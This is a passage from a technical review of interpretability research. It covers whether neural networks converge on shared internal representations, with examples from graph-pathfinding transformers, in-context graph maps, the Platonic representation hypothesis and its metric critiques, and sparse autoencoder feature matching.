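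In the second layer, the researchers found attention heads that focus on edges touching the current node and others that focus on edges touching the target. From this they inferred an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Place all the edges in the spectral layout of the line graph.
2. Measure the distance from each edge at the current node to each edge at the target.
3. Find the closest pair, move along its edge from the current node, and repeat until reaching the target.

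Suppose the path runs from node 0 to node 2 on the six-node cycle. The edges at node 0 lead to nodes 1 and 5. If the six edges are at the corners of a hexagon of radius 1, the edge to node 1 is 1 away from the nearest edge at node 2, while the edge to node 5 is 1.73 away. The algorithm therefore moves to node 1.

When run as an ordinary program, the algorithm found the shortest path in 99.32% of the tests. One eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers used more for the rest. They seem to have chosen the number by checking when the algorithm succeeded, which would make 99.32% a best case. Two methods that are both right over 99% of the time will agree on most answers even if they work differently. It would be more informative to compare the program's mistakes with the network's, or to patch the edge positions and see whether the network changes its route.

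Cohen and colleagues tested one prediction of their proposed algorithm. A graph with 10 nodes can have up to 45 edges, so they expected a network to need more than 45 dimensions. Networks with at least 64 dimensions learned the task, and one with 32 failed. The 32-dimension network succeeded when graphs were limited to 15 or 25 edges, but failed when the limit was 35. These results fit the algorithm, but any method that stores each edge separately might need as many dimensions.

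Circuit tracing replaces parts of a network with more interpretable features and follows how they contribute to an answer. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) applied it to a similar task, using five-layer transformers that found paths and small patterns such as triangles. To find the path from node 4 to node 7 through node 5, a network merged information about the two edges on that path. The merging happened mostly in the first two layers when graphs had 40% of the possible edges, and relied more on the third layer when they had 60%.

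Dai and colleagues drew the graphs for each experiment from one larger graph, which these networks also memorised. A network trained on parts of a 10-node graph learned the whole graph before it learned to use only the edges in its input. Where a network stored a node's neighbours depended on the network's size. With 192 dimensions, the embeddings alone were enough to recover every neighbour, while with 96 dimensions the information was spread more evenly across the layers. Dai and colleagues didn't test for a spectral layout, so their results don't contradict those of Cohen and colleagues. But constantly renaming the nodes makes memorisation useless, so the two training methods may well favour different algorithms.

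### Graphs inferred from a prompt

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, asked whether a language model can form a map of a graph without further training. They assigned unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", to the graph's nodes and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long list of the words visited on a random walk. For rings, they used random pairs of neighbours instead. Their main tests of how the map develops used a 16-node grid, a 10-node ring and a 30-node honeycomb.

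The researchers averaged the model's internal representations of each word over the most recent part of the prompt. As the prompt grew longer, the first two principal components of these averages came to resemble the grid or ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, as they were on the ring. The Dirichlet energy fell as the layout formed. Shortly after it reached its minimum, the model became much better at predicting a valid next word. The researchers prove that if the energy is as low as possible without the layout collapsing, the first two components are exactly the spectral layout.

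In the grid, the gaps between nodes were wider in the middle than at the edges, which the researchers attribute to the walk visiting the middle more often. However, even when all nodes are equally common, the middle gap in the spectral layout of a 4 × 4 grid is 1.4 times as wide as the outer ones.

The new layout doesn't always replace the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet the model learned to follow the new order, so the components that explained the most variance were not the ones that reflected the task.

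A model could also predict valid words by remembering which words had appeared next to each other. Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with what it would be if the model knew a node's neighbours after seeing the node once, or after seeing it twice. Llama's accuracy matched neither case, because it rose slowly at first and then suddenly faster. This rules out perfect copying after one or two examples, but not a less reliable form of copying.

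Copying could even create the layout. Suppose attention replaces each word's vector with an equal mixture of that vector and the average of its neighbours' vectors. On the six-node cycle, this multiplies each wave by $1 - \lambda/4$. The hexagon waves keep 75% of their strength, the triangle waves keep 25%, and the odd-even wave disappears. Principal components would then tend to show a hexagon, even though the model had only mixed each word's vector with those of its neighbours.

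*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tests the two accounts on the same model with prompts that mix walks on two competing graphs. A model that simply copies should treat the graphs alike, whereas one that infers structure may favour some kinds of graph. The results fitted the second prediction. The model also represented both graphs' layouts at once, in subspaces at right angles to each other. Patching and steering its internal representations changed its predictions, which is good evidence that the model uses the layout, however it forms.

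That use may be quite limited. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) confirms that models form such layouts but finds that they often can't use them flexibly. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can use a layout to continue a walk without being able to use it for a new task. For some combinations of model and graph, the layout formed early and then deteriorated.

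### Good routes from an incoherent map

Choosing valid next steps doesn't require an accurate map either. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. They used one street map and three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with noise added, and random walks. The models nearly always proposed legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed the map from the models' routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which ran impossibly over other streets.

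They tested whether models allow the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. Models often failed this test, and many did not recover when forced to take a detour. Those trained on random walks did better, probably because such routes cover more of the map and include more unusual turns.

In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues tested whether models apply the underlying structure when they learn a related task. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately did not use Newton's law of gravitation when the researchers trained it further to predict forces. The experiment doesn't involve a graph, but it supports the same distinction between predicting a sequence and learning the system that produced it.

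These results don't rule out spectral layouts in the street models, because Vafa and colleagues mainly judged the models by their outputs. A spectral layout shows roughly which places are close together, but it drops the rougher waves that help distinguish real streets from missing ones. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate. A model could therefore have a reasonable layout of Manhattan and still get individual streets wrong. The training data also differ, since the path-star networks were trained on every edge directly, while streets appeared only as parts of routes in the street models' data.

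### Comparisons between seeds

The studies of graphs cover many tasks and designs, but provide much less evidence about separate training runs than the studies of groups do.

| Study | Graphs | Networks | Comparison between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noroozizadeh and colleagues | Large path-stars and branching versions, four small graphs | Transformers, Mamba models and simple networks | None reported |
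| Cohen and colleagues | About 12 million graphs of 3 to 10 nodes | Two-layer transformers with 1, 2, 4 or 8 heads, and several widths from 32 dimensions up | None reported |
| Dai and colleagues | Parts of larger graphs, including ones with 10 and 50 nodes | Five-layer transformers, with widths of 96 and 192 compared | None in the main text |
| Park and colleagues | Grids, rings and honeycombs of several sizes | Five public models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters | None, since they trained no models |

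The graph results show that networks of different designs can develop similar layouts, but not how often networks of one design do so when only the random seed changes. For groups, by contrast, researchers in four studies trained between 50 and 151 networks of one design on the same task.

This would be easy to test on the small graphs. Researchers could train 100 linear networks on the 15-node cycle, starting from small embeddings, and count how many mainly use the pair of waves with the lowest eigenvalue. They could then check whether a rotation or reflection maps one network's layout onto another's. A connected graph without symmetry would allow a stricter comparison, because its eigenvalues are usually all different. Each eigenvector is then fixed except for its sign and length, so two spectral layouts should match axis by axis.

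## Do larger networks agree more?

Some researchers argue that networks represent the world more similarly as they get larger. If so, two small networks that add using different frequencies may differ because they are too small, and larger ones would learn the same structure. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on images and text, where there is no known structure to check against, so the conclusion depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

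### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph and its caption are like two shadows of one scene, and a network trained on either might recover something of the scene itself. Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger networks should agree more:

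- Larger networks usually learn more tasks, and fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few.
- If there is a single best internal representation, a larger network is more likely to come close to it.
- Networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may get stronger with size.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, each with its own unique image and its own unique caption. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, its internal representations $f$ satisfy

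$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur close together and $c$ is a constant. Images and captions correspond one to one, so these probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on images and one trained on captions therefore place the events in the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. The logarithm is the same measure of association that Karkada and colleagues used to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle.

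The argument is weaker for addition modulo a prime, where the frequencies are interchangeable, so larger networks have no single best frequency to converge on. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks, and accept that special-purpose systems might not converge.

To test the hypothesis, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten images that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

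$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i)\cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of image-caption pairs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of item $i$. The researchers compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with five groups of vision models. For each pair of models, they tried every combination of layers and kept the highest score.

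Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning that the models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks were more alike. But many of the 78 had learned from artificial images, so the weaker models may have differed because of their unusual training data.

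### Similarity that comes from width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that similarity scores can rise with network size even if the networks have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions in an internal representation. CKA adds up the squared correlations between the dimensions of one network and those of the other. Chance correlations are small, but their squares are all positive, so they accumulate.

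If two networks give $n$ items independent random vectors with $d$ dimensions, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, so wider networks score higher by chance. With 1,000 items, CKA is about 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.51 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Trained networks usually concentrate their variation in fewer directions, which makes this effect smaller. Width hardly inflates the nearest-neighbour score, because its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

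Depth also raises scores, because researchers often report only the best-matching pair of layers. Two ten-layer networks have 100 possible pairs, and two 32-layer networks have 1,024. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but it still favours deeper networks.

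Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images.
2. Recalculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, exactly as in the original analysis.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the original score $s$ with $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or with zero if $s$ is below $\tau$.

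A raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80, for example, becomes 0.25.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Pairs with more capable language models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but a version of CKA that is sensitive to the distances between nearby items showed no agreement after correction.

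Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods rather than one overall geometry. They present this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbourhoods. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from their results, arguing that the apparent alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations and that the hypothesis needs a better account of what makes an internal representation stand for something in the world.

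### Coarse and fine agreement

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) question the surviving neighbourhood result too. They point out that ten neighbours out of 1,024 images are roughly the closest 1%. With so few images, a photograph of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbours only because there is nothing closer. Two models can then agree on the broad category while organising the details differently.

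They tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. With a single neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they counted the closest 1% as neighbours, the score stayed stable. With ten neighbours out of a million, stronger language models no longer aligned better with vision, but they did with the closest 1%.

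Finding the same ten items among 15 million is a strict test, and 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. But pairs of vision models and pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the strictness of the test doesn't fully explain the drop. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local is coarse agreement about categories.

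Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. Across 55 models, they used the trend among the older ones to predict the alignment of the newer ones. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the prediction was less accurate than assuming that all the newer models had the same average alignment. On two measures closer to predicting text, the trend partly continued. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists for newer language models if the captions are informative enough, even with calibrated scores. The two studies disagree about whether alignment has levelled off, but both find much less agreement between vision and language models than between models of the same kind.

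In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, longer captions reduced this gap, but the benefit stopped at between 100 and 250 words. RSA between the two kinds of model was 0.75 when the researchers kept only the three strongest directions in each, and fell to 0.55 when they included the rest. The weaker directions in each model contain consistent information, but the two kinds of model organise it differently.

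*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains the dispute by ordering definitions of agreement from weak to strict. The Platonic hypothesis is that networks agree in the strictest sense, but the main evidence for it, overlapping neighbourhoods, meets one of the weakest definitions.

Numbers avoid some of these problems. The number 37 in one model corresponds exactly to 37 in another, whereas an image can have many good captions. The set from 0 to 999 also includes every whole number in that range, so a larger sample can't add closer neighbours between them. But like RSA, the nearest-neighbour score can miss a shared algorithm. Modulo 7, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 6 on the circle with frequency 1, but 3 and 4 on the circle with frequency 2. No number has the same neighbours on both circles, so the score using two neighbours per number is 0, below the 0.33 expected by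 chance.

### Matching single features

Researchers can also compare networks one feature at a time, often with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each internal representation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ideally, each direction stands for one recognisable feature, such as whether a text mentions cats.

However, the dictionary depends on the seed. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on text embeddings from a fixed Gemini model. At three dictionary sizes, they retrained the autoencoder with a second seed and matched the directions one to one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also counted how many directions had a match in every larger dictionary.

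| Dictionary size | Matched with the other seed | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

The Gemini model was the same throughout, so these percentages, like those from refitting a probe, measure the tool's reliability, not agreement between networks. McCann's study of Pythia-70m instead applied one fixed tool to separately trained networks.

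The share of matching directions falls as the dictionary grows, but their number rises. Peng and colleagues offer an explanation. They assume that a model builds its internal representations from a fixed set of features, and prove that, under certain conditions, a sparse dictionary recovers the most common features first. Larger dictionaries would then add rarer features, which are harder to recover reliably. In line with this, more common features were more likely to reappear in all the larger dictionaries. But the largest dictionary in the table also used twice as many directions per text as the other two, so size was not the only difference.

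Two dictionaries can differ even if the network is identical. For example, one dictionary can describe every point on a circle using positive weights on three directions 120 degrees apart. A second dictionary could describe the same circle using the three directions halfway between those. The closest directions in the two dictionaries would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match.

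Peng and colleagues also compared two different models, Gemini and Nemotron, by matching features that were active on the same texts. Of the 131,072 features in each model, about 11,000 (8%) matched at a correlation threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) at 0.5. One shared feature responded to trigonometric half-angle identities. They didn't retrain the autoencoders at this size with new seeds, so we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the models rather than from training the autoencoders.

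Retraining the language model gives more direct evidence. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four transformers, each with three million parameters, that differed only in their initial weights and the order of their training data. For each token in its context, the researchers estimated how changes to each of the model's 16 attention heads would affect the prediction of that token compared with predictions in general. They then plotted the resulting 16 numbers per token in two dimensions.

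In all four runs, the same kinds of token, such as word beginnings, word endings and spaces, tended to occupy the same parts of the plot. The plots also developed similarly during training. But the researchers judged the similarity largely by eye, and it concerns how the attention heads affect broad classes of token. In the main run, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variance, so the plots could look alike even if finer details differed. Tokens containing digits formed their own stripe, which doesn't show whether the runs arranged individual numbers, such as 17 and 18, in the same way. All four networks were the same size, so we can't tell from this study whether larger ones agree more.

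### Scale and mathematical structure

For numbers, larger networks seem to learn more structure, but it is less clear that they agree more. When Fu and colleagues probed public models, the smallest already agreed with the largest on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so agreement had almost no room to increase. Only the largest, whose training text also differed, did well on remainders after division by 3, 7 and 9.

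For groups, wider networks may agree more just because they keep more features. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survived training when the embeddings had more dimensions. Suppose each run modulo 113 keeps a random selection of the 56 available frequencies. If every run keeps five, on average 9% of one run's frequencies will also appear in another. If every run keeps 28, the share is 50%, and if every run keeps all 56, it is 100%. Agreement rises even though no frequency is more likely to be kept than any other. In the theory of very wide networks, neurons spread evenly over all the frequencies, which is the end point of this process.

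Other results for groups don't show a simple effect of size. Zhong and colleagues' wider networks learned the Clock instead of the Pizza only at a higher share of learnable attention, so width can affect which algorithm a network learns. Chughtai and colleagues' transformers used fewer irreps than their smaller MLPs, though the designs also differed. Li, Guo and Andreas found the same two shuffle-tracking algorithms in models of various sizes.

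In the work on graphs, width affected whether Cohen and colleagues' networks learned shortest paths and where Dai and colleagues' networks stored a node's neighbours. Neither result is about agreement between runs.

None of these studies trained networks from many random seeds at several sizes on the same mathematical object. The 120 shuffles of five objects would be a good choice for this test, because their irreps are not interchangeable. Researchers could train 50 networks at each of five widths, with the same design and training pairs, and record which irreps each network uses. They could then compare the overlap between runs with what would be expected if each run had picked the same number of irreps at random. If the overlap exceeded that baseline by a larger margin in wider networks, those networks would be converging on the same irreps and not merely using more of them.
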